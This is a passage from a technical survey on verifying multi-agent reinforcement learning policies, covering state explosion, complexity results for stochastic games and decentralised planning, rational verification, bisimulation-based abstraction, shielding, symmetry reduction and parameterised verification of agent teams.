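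The input to each network grows much more slowly than the number of states. Two coordinates describe a robot's position on the grid, so a network that observes all five robots takes in ten numbers, although there are ten billion joint states. Farooq and Iqbal's drones each observe 14 numbers regardless of team size, plus messages from their neighbours. With a small input, a network needs less computation and its individual decisions can be easier to verify, but the decisions of several networks can still combine in just as many ways over a run.

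### Where each verification method fails

Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2023) conclude in *Learning Safe Control for Multi-Robot Systems* that combining all the agents' states into one verification problem is generally not tractable. Different methods fail at different steps.

**Listing states** fails while the tool is still building the model. According to *COOL-MC* (2022), building the model takes most of the time, and calculating probabilities afterwards takes almost none. Fixing the policies removes the choice between joint actions, but random outcomes still multiply. If each of ten robots either moves as intended or slips, a single joint action can lead to $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ next states.

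**Symbolic encodings.** Some model checkers avoid listing every state by storing a set of states as a decision diagram, a graph of yes-or-no tests on the bits that encode a state. Identical parts of the graph are stored only once, so a huge set may have a small diagram if it is regular enough.

The order of the tests strongly affects the diagram's size. Suppose a diagram detects collisions between five robots, with each robot's cell written as a seven-bit number. If it tests all the bits of one robot before starting on the next, then by the fifth robot it needs a separate node for every possible set of four occupied cells, or about 3.9 million nodes. If it tests the first bit of every robot, then the second bit of every robot, and so on, it only needs to record which robots' numbers have matched so far. After each round there are at most 52 cases, the number of ways to divide five robots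 into groups.

The diagram grows large again when the data has no such pattern. For example, a diagram of failure probabilities needs a separate endpoint for every different probability. A neural policy is also hard to represent this way, because it is a long calculation with no obvious short description in terms of these bits. Querying the network in every state would produce the same state-by-state list that the diagram was meant to replace.

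**Constraints over several networks.** A constraint solver uses the networks' equations to search for an input that violates the property. Many networks consist of ReLU units, which pass on a positive input and otherwise output zero. The solver may have to consider both cases for each unit, or up to $2^m$ combinations for $m$ units. Marzari and colleagues note that the worst-case amount of computation is exponential in the size of the network, and the problem is NP-hard even for one network.

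To check whether robots A and B can both choose "go", the solver needs both networks in the same problem. Five networks with 512 units each have 2,560 units in total, and checking ten consecutive steps takes 25,600 because every step needs its own copy of each network. Solvers can rule out most combinations without trying them, but in 2023 Garg and colleagues put the practical limit at a few hundred units. In the 2026 comparison by Marzari and colleagues, tools that compute bounds scale better than exact solvers. That comparison covers only single decisions by single policies, so it does not show how either kind of tool performs on a team.

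**Sets in continuous space.** Real drones move through continuous space, so a verifier cannot list all their possible positions. Reachability analysis instead computes a set that contains every state they can reach. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability methods usually solve an equation on a grid of points covering the joint state space. With 20 points per dimension, a drone with three position and three velocity coordinates needs $20^6$, or 64 million, points. Two such drones need about $4 \times 10^{15}$.

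Other methods track a simple shape, such as a range for each coordinate. Ten drones then need only ten times as many ranges as one, but the ranges can be too wide to prove anything. Suppose one vehicle is somewhere on a one-metre stretch of road and another follows exactly three metres behind. A separate range for each position allows any gap between two and four metres, so a verifier with only those ranges cannot prove that the gap stays above 2.5 metres.

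In *Scalable Forward Reachability Analysis of Multi-Agent Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, Gates, Newton and Gatsis (2023) accept some of this imprecision to gain speed. In the systems they study, such as a platoon of vehicles, each agent is affected only by its neighbours, so they solve a smaller problem for each agent, starting from ranges for that agent and its neighbours. They report that this takes much less time than treating the team as one system. The result is sound because the computed sets contain every reachable state, but the sets may also contain unsafe states that never occur. Marzari and colleagues warn that sets of this kind become more conservative as the time horizon gets longer.

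**Agents with memory.** Adding each agent's memory to the state multiplies the count again. If each of the five grid robots remembers its last five actions, it has $5^5 = 3{,}125$ possible memories, and the team has about $3 \times 10^{17}$ combinations of memories for each of its ten billion combinations of positions. Recurrent networks make the problem worse. A verifier can divide their possible memory vectors into a finite number of regions, but Marzari and colleagues point out that this number grows exponentially with the length of the vector.

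Excluding memories that no real run produces would help, but *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that existing tools for recurrent networks are not designed to identify feasible histories. This is a particular problem for teams, because what one agent can remember depends on what the others did. Finding the memories that robot A can actually have may require analyzing the whole team's runs, even if the property concerns only A's next action.

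### Why training copes and exhaustive checking does not

Agents regularly learn to act in state spaces too large for any verifier to list. Training maximises average reward, and each state counts towards that average in proportion to how often the agents visit it. A state that occurs in one run in a million has almost no influence on the result, and the agents may never reach it during training.

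A network also doesn't store a separate action for every state. Gross's Pokémon agents used networks with four layers of 256 neurons, or roughly 200,000 weights, and trained on 50,000 battles. When training adjusts the weights to improve the action in one state, it also changes the actions in similar states. The network therefore outputs an action for every state, including states that never came up in training. That action is often sensible, and if it isn't, the average reward may hardly change.

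The bridge-maintenance agent learned a large task, but its policy was less safe than it could have been. The trained policy had a 3.5% probability of a safety violation over 20 years, while the lowest achievable probability was 0%. Gross made up the deterioration rates, so these figures don't measure the risk to real bridges.

A proof cannot assume that the network acts sensibly in states nobody has checked. A limit on the probability of a collision allows some collisions, so a verifier can leave some states unexplored, but only if it has a sound bound on the probability of reaching them. For example, if the explored part of the model contributes a collision probability of 0.6%, and runs leave that part with probability at most 0.3%, the total collision probability is at most 0.9%.

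The number of states a proof must cover also depends on which agents it leaves free to take any action. For example, a guarantee for the runner of Gleave and colleagues against any blocker would have to cover every situation a blocker could create. On the grid, five frozen, deterministic robots visit at most 201 states in 200 steps. If one robot is free and the other four ignore it, the limit rises to 201 × 100 = 20,100. With two free robots, it is about two million. If the frozen robots react to the free ones, their paths can change too, and the number of reachable states can be much larger.

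## Is the multi-agent problem harder in theory, or only larger?

Ten robots have far more joint states than one, but a larger problem is not always harder in theory. Complexity theory distinguishes size from difficulty by studying how fast the computation grows with the size of the input. Results for multi-agent systems range from mild to prohibitive, largely because they concern three different tasks: checking policies that are already fixed, checking one agent against everything the others might do, and finding policies that satisfy the property. Results about finding policies are easy to mistake for results about checking them.

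### Checking fixed policies

Fixing every policy leaves an induced Markov chain. Let $x_s$ be the probability of a collision starting from state $s$. It is 1 in a collision state and 0 in any state from which no collision can follow. In every other state it is an average over the next states:

$$x_s = \sum_{s'} P_\pi(s' \mid s)\, x_{s'}.$$

This gives one linear equation per state, and Gaussian elimination solves $m$ such equations in roughly $m^3$ steps. Checking fixed policies is therefore in P, the class of problems whose solution time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. The number of agents affects the calculation only through the number of states.

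Leaving one agent's choices open turns the chain into an MDP, and finding the highest or lowest collision probability is still in P. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013, first presented in 2000) cites a 1987 proof by Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis that solving an MDP is P-complete, meaning that it is among the hardest problems in P.

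These results measure the input by the number of listed states, but people usually write models as programs. A program for ten robots on the grid is about ten times as long as a program for one, yet it describes $10^{20}$ joint states. Measured against program length, the problem's complexity rises to PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. To check whether frozen, deterministic robots ever collide, a verifier can follow their single run and remember only the current joint state and a step counter. For ten robots, each takes about 20 digits to store, but the run may last $10^{20}$ steps before it repeats.

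A much faster general method is unlikely, because the problem is PSPACE-complete, which means it is in PSPACE and at least as hard as every other problem in that class. It is this hard because a team of agents can simulate a computer. If each agent represents one memory cell and changes its state in response to the others, $n$ very simple agents can carry out any computation that fits in $n$ cells. Checking whether the team ever reaches a bad state then amounts to checking whether the computation ever outputs "yes". Kozen proved a closely related result in 1977, that it is PSPACE-complete to decide whether a given set of finite automata (machines with finitely many states) all accept some common input.

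The same argument works for a single agent whose state contains $n$ variables, such as the condition ratings of $n$ bridges. So for fixed policies with finite memory, the multi-agent problem is only larger.

### Preparing for any behaviour

If the verifier has A's policy but not B's, it can fix A and let B do anything. This is again an MDP, so the verifier can find the worst B in polynomial time. With several unknown agents, it can merge them into one opponent that sees the whole state and chooses all their actions. Real agents see less and coordinate less well, so the calculated harm may be more than they could cause, but never less. Gleave and colleagues showed that harmful opponents exist by training some, whereas this calculation bounds the harm any opponent can do.

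At the junction, the worst B goes every time. To meet the 1% limit, A has to be as cautious as B was in the trained pair, and go with a probability of about 0.1% or less at each meeting. If B's designer takes the same precaution, there is only a 2% chance that either robot goes in ten meetings. The collision probability is then about 0.001%, a thousand times lower than the limit, but the robots hardly ever cross.

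Designing a policy for A that withstands every B is harder than checking one, because both sides now have choices. In a turn-based stochastic game, where only one player moves in each state, deciding whether A can guarantee a given probability is in both NP and co-NP, as Parker notes and Condon proved in 1992. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time, and in co-NP if every "no" answer does. Here the certificate is a good policy for A if the answer is "yes" and a good policy for B if it is "no", and checking either one means solving an MDP. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for these games or proved that none exists.

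### How a model checker solves a game

Parker describes the practical method, value iteration. Player 1 wants to reach a goal, and player 2 wants to prevent it. The algorithm starts with the value 1 in goal states and 0 everywhere else. It then updates every other state repeatedly:

$$x_s^{k} = \begin{cases} \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, x_{s'}^{k-1} & \text{if player 1 moves in } s,\\[4pt] \min_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, x_{s'}^{k-1} & \text{if player 2 moves in } s. \end{cases}$$

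After $k$ rounds, $x_s^k$ is the probability of reaching the goal within $k$ steps if both players play optimally. Neither player needs memory or randomness to play optimally when the number of steps is unlimited.

Simultaneous moves change this. Consider a version of the junction in which a robot leaves for good once it has crossed. A wants to get across safely within ten meetings, and B is hostile. If exactly one robot goes, A succeeds, either because it has crossed or because B has left the way clear. If both go, they crash and A fails. If both wait, they meet again. With $k$ meetings left, A's chances are:

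| | B goes | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| A goes | 0 | 1 |
| A waits | 1 | $v_{k-1}$ |

Here $v_{k-1}$ is A's chance of success with one meeting fewer, and $v_0 = 0$. The model checker solves a small table like this in every state, by linear programming. In this case the solution is

$$v_k = \frac{1}{2 - v_{k-1}}, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad \tfrac12,\ \tfrac23,\ \tfrac34,\ \dots,\ v_k = \frac{k}{k+1}.$$

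With ten meetings, A can guarantee success with probability 10/11, or about 91%, by going with probability 1/11 at the first meeting, 1/10 at the second, and so on up to 1/2 at the last. If A followed a deterministic plan, a B that knew the plan could always defeat it.

A turn-based model would give a badly wrong answer here. If A moves first, B sees the move and copies it, so A's chance of success is 0. If B moves first, A sees the move and does the opposite, so A's chance is 1.

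The example also shows why it is hard to know when to stop iterating. With no limit on the number of meetings, the true value is 1, but $v_k$ approaches it slowly. A tool that stops when the value changes by less than one millionth stops after about 1,000 rounds and reports 0.999, an error a thousand times larger than that threshold. Grobelna and colleagues study stopping rules for this kind of game.

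In *Automatic Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Systems*, Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues (2020) implemented the method for simultaneous moves in PRISM-games 3.0. A user names a coalition of agents and asks for the highest probability of success the coalition can guarantee, whatever the other agents do. The largest model listed in the paper has three players, more than 3.3 million states and almost 18 million transitions. The researchers solved every model in under two hours with 16 GB of memory allocated to the program.

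One of their examples has two robots on a 24 by 24 grid, with 330,626 states. It took just under four minutes to find the best guarantee that robot 1 could reach its goal within 24 steps without a crash. A third robot would multiply the states by several hundred, to around 190 million, more than fifty times the largest model they report. In complexity theory, the problem of finding the value of a two-player game with simultaneous moves is in PSPACE when the input lists every state.

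Agents often have different goals that are not directly opposed. When they do, PRISM-games looks for a Nash equilibrium, and among the equilibria of each small game it picks one with the highest total reward. This takes much more computation than the zero-sum case. With the faster of two solvers, Kwiatkowska and colleagues solved a single game with eight actions per player in less than two seconds. One game with twelve actions per player has 523,251 equilibria and took 6,368 seconds. The model checker may have to solve a game like this in every state and every round of value iteration.

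In the robot example, neither player has more than three actions, but a coalition of two grid robots has 25. *Multi-player Equilibria Verification for Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2020) extends the method from two coalitions to three or more. Parker also points out that decision diagrams have helped with turn-based games, but that it is unclear how to use them when every state requires solving a linear program or computing an equilibrium.

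### Finding policies for agents that see different things

If a team shares one goal and every agent sees the whole state, a planner can treat the joint action as the action of one large agent, so the problem is an ordinary MDP. Partial observation makes planning harder, even for a single agent. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed that planning over a limited number of steps then becomes PSPACE-complete. Bernstein and colleagues proved that the same task is NEXP-complete if two agents have different observations.

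NEXP is like NP, except that a certificate may be exponentially long and checking it may take exponential time. Here the certificate is a joint policy, which gives each agent an action for every history it might observe. P and NEXP are provably different, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists for this problem. Solving it exactly probably takes doubly exponential time, such as $2^{2^n}$, in the worst case.

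The proof by Bernstein and colleagues uses a tiling puzzle. The puzzle is to decide whether a huge square grid can be filled using a given set of tile types, with rules about which types may lie next to each other. In the corresponding game, two agents each receive their own random grid position, one bit at a time, and then name a tile for it. The team loses a point if the positions are the same but the tiles differ, if the positions are neighbours but the tiles don't fit, or if agent 1 gets the corner square and names the wrong starting tile. Since neither agent knows the other's position, they can avoid every loss only if both have memorised the same valid tiling of the grid.

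A grid with $2^{20}$ squares on each side has about a trillion squares, but revealing the positions takes only 80 steps. A single agent that saw both positions would have a much easier task, because it could choose a fitting pair of tiles each time without a consistent plan for the rest of the grid. Two agents are enough for this result, and adding more leaves the problem in the same class, so the jump from PSPACE to NEXP comes from what the agents cannot see.

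The result applies to finding a joint policy, not to checking one. Bernstein and colleagues show that the problem is in NEXP with an algorithm that guesses a joint policy and then evaluates it. Only the evaluation resembles what a verifier does with trained policies, because training has already produced a joint policy, good or bad, without the exact search. If the policies have finite memory, checking them is again the Markov chain problem, with the memories included in the state.

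Many practical teams are also easier than the worst case. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2011) identifies problems with complexity between P and NEXP, such as those where each agent's actions affect only its own part of the state. It gives polynomial-time algorithms for two useful classes of tasks with a definite goal. Allowing communication did not change the worst-case complexity of any class it considers.

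A team problem can be rewritten exactly as a single-agent MDP, but this does not avoid the difficulty. In *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) writes that the new MDP has continuous states, and that updating them requires knowing the transition and observation probabilities. He therefore regards the rewritten problem as a planning tool that helps with learning only under further assumptions.

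The problem is even harder when time is unlimited. Formulas in alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) can state that a team of agents has a strategy to enforce some property. If agents see only part of the state and can remember their whole history, checking these formulas is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm gives the right answer for every input, however long it runs. Researchers had long cited an unpublished argument for this result before Dima and Ţiplea (2011), in *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable*, published a formal proof with three agents, two of them on the same team.

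Any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can be translated into a game. At a given moment, the different runs that could have occurred represent the cells of the machine's memory tape. Agent 1 can't distinguish between the runs in certain neighbouring pairs, so it must act the same way in both runs of a pair. Agent 2 is under the same constraint for the next pair. Together, these constraints pass information from cell to cell, as the machine would. The team can avoid an error forever if and only if the machine never halts, and no algorithm can decide that for all machines.

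Berthon, Maubert and Murano (2018) show in *Decidability results for ATL\*, with imperfect information and perfect recall* that the problem becomes decidable again when observations are hierarchical, meaning that the agents can be ranked so that each one sees at least as much as the next. Madani, Hanks and Condon showed in 1999 that planning is undecidable even for a single agent with partial observation if outcomes are random and time is unlimited. All these results concern whether a suitable strategy exists among infinitely many, so they do not prevent a verifier from checking a trained team with finite memory.

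### Assuming that the other agents are rational

Preparing for every possible B made the robots useless, and B's actual policy may be unavailable. In *Rational Verification*, Wooldridge, Gutierrez and colleagues (2016) propose assuming instead that agents pursue their own goals sensibly, and checking what happens in a Nash equilibrium. The check can be whether a property holds in at least one equilibrium or whether it holds in all of them.

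*On the Complexity of Rational Verification* (Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues, 2022) reports that when the agents' goals and the property are LTL formulas, the main problems are 2EXPTIME-complete, meaning they take doubly exponential time in the worst case, even when the model's states are listed explicitly. Ordinary LTL model checking is in PSPACE. Rational verification is harder because the verifier must also rule out profitable deviations. If an agent misses its goal in an equilibrium run, the other agents must be able to combine to stop it from reaching that goal by switching strategy. The verifier therefore has to solve a worst-case game for each such agent.

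Rational verification is much easier when agents have simpler goals. Gutierrez and colleagues show that when agents have goals about long-run average reward, which are closer to what reinforcement learning maximises, checking whether an LTL property holds in some equilibrium is PSPACE-complete. But if agents see only part of the state, rational verification is undecidable.

Tools exist for some versions of the problem. *Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis* (2020) describes EVE, which checks whether an LTL property holds in at least one equilibrium or in all of them. *Rational Verification for Probabilistic Systems*, by Gutierrez, Hammond and colleagues, extends the theory to stochastic games. *Rational verification and checking for Nash and subgame-perfect equilibria in graph games* (2023) studies a version that suits a designer who controls one agent. The input includes that agent's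 possible strategies, and only the other agents are assumed to be rational.

The weak point is the assumption that learned agents are in equilibrium. Zhang and colleagues call Nash equilibrium the standard goal of multi-agent learning, but learners may circle around one forever. Even agents close to an equilibrium can violate a property that holds at it. Suppose two robots meet once, and each can cross or wait. Crossing alone is worth 1 to a robot, waiting is worth 0, and a crash is worth -9 to each. There are three equilibria. In two, one robot always crosses and the other always waits, so they never crash. In the third, each crosses with probability 10%, so they crash with probability 1%.

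The trained pair, in which A always goes and B goes once in a thousand meetings, is not an equilibrium, because B would do better by never going. B's mistake loses it only 0.009 per meeting, so the training signal against it is weak, but it causes all the collisions. A verifier that replaced the trained pair with the nearest equilibrium would report a collision probability of zero.

Some learning methods do have convergence guarantees, but for a different kind of equilibrium. Garrido-Merchán notes that self-play with "no-regret" learners, which in the long run do at least as well as any single fixed action would have done, reaches coarse correlated equilibria. These are patterns of joint play, possibly correlated, in which no agent would gain by committing in advance to one fixed action. Every Nash equilibrium is one, but there are many others. In one such equilibrium at the junction, A goes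 alone in 9 of 19 meetings, B goes alone in another 9, and they crash in the remaining one. Each robot earns 0 on average, and neither would do better by always going or always waiting. The crash probability is about 5.3%, compared with at most 1% in every Nash equilibrium, so a 1% limit that holds in all Nash equilibria may not hold for no-regret learners.

When there are several equilibria, it also matters which one the agents reach. Garrido-Merchán points out that independent learners with some randomness tend towards the less risky equilibrium, even if another would give everyone a higher reward. PRISM-games selects for high total reward, so it may analyse an equilibrium that such learners would not reach.

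Wooldridge and colleagues defend the approach by arguing that ordinary model checking leaves out the agents' incentives. Agents in an open system belong to different owners with different aims, so there may be no single specification for the whole system. Checking every possible behaviour also means checking many that no sensible owner would want. Their example is eBay, where bidders wait until the last moment because auctions have a fixed deadline. A designer who ignored the bidders' incentives would not have predicted this. They also argue that a system outside equilibrium is unstable, because at least one participant has a reason to change its strategy.

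This is a good argument for using rational verification to design rules, such as who has priority at a junction, before anyone has trained an agent, but a weaker one for using it to certify particular networks, which can be checked directly. For frozen policies that see the full state, a verifier can also test the assumption of equilibrium by fixing all the policies except one, solving the resulting MDP, and measuring how much the remaining agent could gain by changing its policy. If one robot could gain a lot, its operator has a strong incentive to retrain it, and a guarantee for the current team may not last long.

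## Can the model be made smaller without losing the guarantee?

Checking a team is PSPACE-complete in the worst case, but a particular model may contain many details that don't affect the property. A verifier can merge states that differ only in those details and check the smaller model. This is called abstraction, and it works only if a property proved for the smaller model also holds for the original.

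### Which merges are safe

Suppose the junction model also records whether robot A approaches from the north or the south, and A keeps the same direction for all ten meetings. The model then has 24 states instead of 12. If B ignores the direction, the same events follow with the same probabilities from "north, three meetings passed" and "south, three meetings passed". For example, the next meeting has a 0.1% risk of collision in both. Merging every such pair restores the original chain, and the collision probability is still 0.996%.

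Now suppose B goes with probability 0.001 when A comes from the north and 0.05 when A comes from the south. The collision probability is 0.996% for a northern start and about 40.1% for a southern one. If a modeller merges the same pairs and averages the two risks, each meeting in the small model has a 2.55% risk, and ten meetings give

$$1 - 0.9745^{10} \approx 0.228.$$

A model checker would report that a limit of 30% holds, although a team that starts from the south violates it.

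Bisimulation is the condition that rules this out. It groups states into blocks so that all the states in a block have the same labels, and any two states $s$ and $t$ in a block have the same probability of moving to each block $C$:

$$\sum_{s' \in C} P_\pi(s' \mid s) = \sum_{s' \in C} P_\pi(s' \mid t).$$

If the policies are not fixed, every joint action in $s$ also needs a match in $t$. The small model then satisfies the same PCTL formulas as the large one.

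An algorithm can find the blocks by starting with one block per combination of labels and splitting any block whose states have different probabilities of moving to each block. At the junction, it starts with "collision" and "no collision". It splits off the states after the tenth meeting, which carry no risk of collision, then the states one meeting earlier, and so on. If B ignores the direction, the algorithm stops at 12 blocks and never separates north from south.

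When no exact match exists, a modeller can assume the higher risk for both directions. The resulting 40.1% is a sound upper bound, but very pessimistic for a northern start.

Neural networks rarely produce exact matches. A network that receives A's direction as an input will usually give slightly different action probabilities for north and south, even if the direction is irrelevant to the task. One way to avoid this is to abstract the environment before training and make the agents learn policies that fit the abstraction.

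### Planning on the small model, learning on the large one

El Mqirmi and colleagues do this for their three flag-collecting robots, whose full model has about 820 million states. They call the method assured multi-agent reinforcement learning.

They start by building an "abstract Markov game", which groups states in which the same facts hold, such as which flags the team has collected. Instead of single actions, the robots choose options. An option is a short policy with a set of starting states and a stopping condition, for example "walk from Hall B to Room C". Some options take longer than others, so the robots choose their next options only when all of them have finished. The probability of moving from one abstract state $\bar s$ to another is a weighted average over the states inside it:

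$$\bar P(\bar s' \mid \bar s, o) = \sum_{s \in \bar s} w_s \sum_{s' \in \bar s'} P(s' \mid s, o).$$

Here $o$ is the joint option and the weights $w_s$ add up to 1. As at the junction, this average is safe only if the grouped states agree.

El Mqirmi and colleagues use stutter bisimulation, which ignores steps that don't change any label. Ordinary bisimulation would be too strict, because a robot may take many such steps across a room. They prove that stutter bisimulation preserves PCTL formulas that contain neither "next" nor a time limit. A bound on the probability that a camera ever catches robot 1 therefore carries over to the full model, but a bound on the probability that this happens within 100 steps doesn't, because the abstract model doesn't preserve the number of steps.

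The strict definition also requires the robots to coordinate their moves between abstract states. Enforcing this during training would interfere with learning, so El Mqirmi and colleagues let each robot finish its option independently. Only formulas about one robot, formulas about a single fact, and formulas whose only operator over time is "eventually" still carry over. For example, "robot 2 stays out of the hall until robot 1 reaches the goal" is no longer covered, because it depends on the relative timing of two robots. The limits in their experiment use only "eventually", so they are still covered.

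The chance of detection in a doorway depends on how the robot crosses it. At the riskiest doorway it is 21% in full view, 14% if partly hidden and 7% if hidden. The researchers therefore build two versions of the abstract game, one with the highest detection probabilities to check safety and one with the lowest to check performance. Their theorem covers only exact matches, so using worst-case values needs a separate argument. For a single robot that argument is easy, since riskier doorways can only make capture more likely. The argument is less obvious for a team, where the capture of one robot may change what the others do.

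El Mqirmi and colleagues then generated 1,000 abstract joint policies and checked them with Storm. Only one met all the constraints. The number of possible abstract joint policies grows exponentially with the number of abstract states, so for a larger team this kind of search could easily miss every safe policy.

Finally, the robots learned detailed policies by deep Q-learning, which trains a network to estimate each action's long-term reward. During training, a shield blocked every action that departed from the chosen abstract policy. The table gives the probability that each robot gets caught.

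| Robot | Limit | Abstract model, worst case | Trained with shield | Trained without shield | Random actions, shield on | Random actions, no shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.485 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.297 | 0.118 | 0.126 | 0.104 | 0.460 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.176 | 0.052 | 0.053 | 0.074 | 0.519 |

Robot 2's probability of capture fell from 0.297 in the abstract model to 0.118 after training, probably because the robot learned to use the hidden routes. With the lowest detection probabilities, robot 2 has a 0.8835 chance of reaching the goal in the abstract model, which leaves at most 0.1165 for capture, very close to the trained result.

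The researchers also trained the robots on the same abstract policy without a shield. The final results were similar, but 61% of training episodes reached a state that the abstract policy forbids. When they also removed the abstraction, robot 2 never reached the goal. The safety limits still held, but mainly because the robots had stopped trying to collect all the flags.

### What still holds when the shield is off

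El Mqirmi and colleagues claim a formal guarantee for testing as well as training, but they switch the shield off for testing. While the shield is on, the guarantee doesn't depend on what the networks have learned, and in the experiment even random actions stayed within the limits. With the shield off, the guarantee holds only if the networks never choose a forbidden action. The robots lost a point for each blocked action in training, which discourages such actions but doesn't prove that the networks will always avoid them.

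The evidence for the unshielded networks is therefore statistical and comes from five training runs, with 10,000 test episodes for each final policy. That is strong evidence for limits this loose. If the cameras never catch robot 1 in 10,000 episodes, its probability of capture is below about 0.03% with 95% confidence, well under the 15% limit. But 10,000 episodes would be too few to support a limit of one in a million.

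An engineer who needs a proof could leave the shield on, or query the frozen networks in every reachable state and check that the abstract policy allows each chosen action. That check might be feasible for three robots, but it would bring back the state-by-state work that abstraction was supposed to avoid. The algorithm that constructs the abstract game has a similar problem, since it takes the full game as input. El Mqirmi and colleagues list a more efficient version as future work.

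### A different method with the same name

*Reinforcement Learning with Quantitative Verification for Assured Multi-Agent Policies* (Riley, Calinescu and colleagues, 2021) also calls its method assured multi-agent reinforcement learning. Both methods extend earlier work on single agents, but Riley and colleagues write the abstract model by hand and do not prove that it matches the detailed environment.

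In their example, two robots patrol a nuclear power plant and must visit each of six rooms three times. The abstract model records which room each robot is in and how often the team has visited each room, which gives at most $6^2 \times 4^6 = 147{,}456$ combinations. One room is radioactive, and each visit adds between 0.03 and 0.07 to the total risk, depending on which doors the robot uses. The limit is 0.20, so three visits by the worst route would exceed it. The robots must also keep enough battery charge and finish the patrol with probability at least 0.8. PRISM finds an abstract policy that meets these constraints, and the robots then learn within it in a more realistic simulator.

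Riley and colleagues ran 200 training episodes with the constraints and 200 without. The unconstrained robots took over 150 episodes to finish the patrol consistently. Their final policy had the lowest possible risk, but it broke the battery limit. The constrained robots learned faster and never exceeded the risk limit. Their battery charge was above the minimum "from very early on", which suggests it fell short in the first few episodes, although the constraints should have prevented that.

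Riley and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees apply to the abstract model and may fail if it leaves out something important. They reduce this risk for the battery by assuming the longest distance between rooms. Riley (2022), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Quantitatively Verified Constraints*, extends the method to cases where the model is wrong. One extension reuses parts of the learned policies so the robots needn't start again, and another revises the constraints while the system is running.

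### Identical agents

Teams often have a source of bisimilar states that single agents lack. If the five robots on the 100-cell grid are interchangeable, swapping two of them produces a state with exactly the same future. The verifier only needs to record how many robots are in each cell, so the number of states falls from $10^{10}$ to

$$\binom{104}{5} = 91{,}962{,}520.$$

There are now about 109 times fewer states, so the failure probabilities take about 0.74 GB of memory instead of 80 GB. For $n$ robots, the largest possible reduction is a factor of $n!$, the number of ways to order them, which is 120 for five. The reduction here is slightly smaller because swapping two robots in the same cell doesn't produce a new state.

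For ten robots, symmetry reduces $10^{20}$ states to about $4.3 \times 10^{13}$, which is still far too many to list. Symmetry helps much more when each agent has only a few states of its own. A hundred agents with four states each have about $10^{60}$ joint states, but the verifier needs only 176,851 if it counts how many agents are in each state instead of tracking each agent separately.

The robots must be interchangeable in their policies as well as their hardware. At the junction, A always goes and B hardly ever does, so swapping them changes what happens afterwards even if they are the same type of machine. Robots that learn separately usually end up with different networks, and then the reduction doesn't apply.

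Many teams train one network and give every agent a copy. This allows the reduction if the network treats the other robots alike. If it receives their positions in a fixed order, its output may change when robots 2 and 3 swap places, which breaks the symmetry. Designers sometimes give each agent an identity number as an input so that copies of the network can take on different roles, but this also breaks the symmetry, as do different goals. A property can also single out an agent, as El Mqirmi and colleagues do with the stricter limit for robot 1. Robots 2 and 3 may still be interchangeable, but the reduction is then at most a factor of 2 instead of 6.

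Symmetry can also make a task harder. If two robots at the junction share a deterministic network and receive the same observation, they either both go or both wait. They need randomness, different observations or different roles to get across safely.

### Checking every team size at once

A warehouse may add robots after verification, and even with symmetry reduction, each new team size needs a separate check. Parameterised verification instead proves a property for all team sizes. It usually relies on a cutoff, a team size such that if the property holds for a team of that size, it holds for every larger team.

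Finding a cutoff is undecidable in general, but Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2013), in *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems*, identify a class of systems where it is easy. All agents are copies of one template, and at each step either one agent acts alone or all of them perform the same action together. The property must hold along every run and may not use "next", which could be used to count the agents. For this class, the smallest cutoff is the number of agents that the property mentions.

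If the property mentions two agents, checking agents 1 and 2 covers every pair, because all agents are identical. Deleting the other agents from a run of a large team leaves a valid run of the two-agent team. Any run of the two-agent team also extends to a larger team if the extra agents copy agent 1, since the copies are then ready for a joint action whenever agent 1 is. The large and two-agent teams therefore allow the same behaviour for agents 1 and 2, apart from the extra steps for copying.

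In their example, robots move along separate tracks, and each must stop in a goal region between positions 2 and 4, using a sensor that may be off by one. One property is that a robot that has halted "knows" that every other robot is in the goal region, meaning that they are there in every situation compatible with its own state. The property mentions two robots, so checking a team of two is enough. That check took less than 0.1 seconds and proved the property for every team of two or more. An ordinary model checker given 90 robots was still building the model after an hour.

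In this class, an agent's next state depends only on its own state and action, so the robots cannot get in each other's way. The junction doesn't fit because its outcome depends on both robots' choices. Other kinds of interaction may have no cutoff. Felli, Gianola and Montali (2020) point out in *SMT-based Safety Verification of Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems* that, for some of these interactions, an earlier procedure has to search for a cutoff and stops without a result if there is none.

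Kouvaros, Botoeva and De Bonis-Campbell (2024), in *Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems*, extend the idea to agents that use a neural network to interpret what they observe. These agents can respond to which actions the team has just performed, but not to who performed them or how many did. One "zero-one agent" can therefore stand in for all the agents that the property doesn't mention. It records whether at least one agent is in each possible state, but not how many. If a property about $m$ agents must hold along every run, the verifier checks $m$ ordinary agents alone, then checks them with the zero-one agent added. The property holds for every team size exactly when both checks succeed.

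The method was tested on a game in which a colony needs a guard at every step. Each agent starts with three health points. Guarding reduces an agent's health by two points, and resting raises it by one, up to a maximum of four. If nobody guards, every agent loses three points. Four agents with a shared network learned to play by deep Q-learning.

The verifier checked whether two agents can both survive for a given number of steps. It found that this is possible for two steps in any colony of two or more agents, but that three, four or five steps require at least three agents. If two agents take turns guarding, both have two points left after two steps, and neither can guard again without dying. Three agents can take turns for longer. Survival is possible in these cases but not guaranteed. The agents can all die in the first step, because the network only determines which agents are willing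 to guard, and a willing agent may still rest.

The calculations were slow even though the network has only one input and eight hidden neurons. Checking three ordinary agents plus the zero-one agent took about 37 minutes over five steps and exceeded the one-hour limit over six. The method only covers properties with a fixed number of steps, because the problem is undecidable when the number of steps is unlimited. Neither this method nor the one from 2013 handles probabilities, so neither could prove that the probability of a collision is at most 1%.

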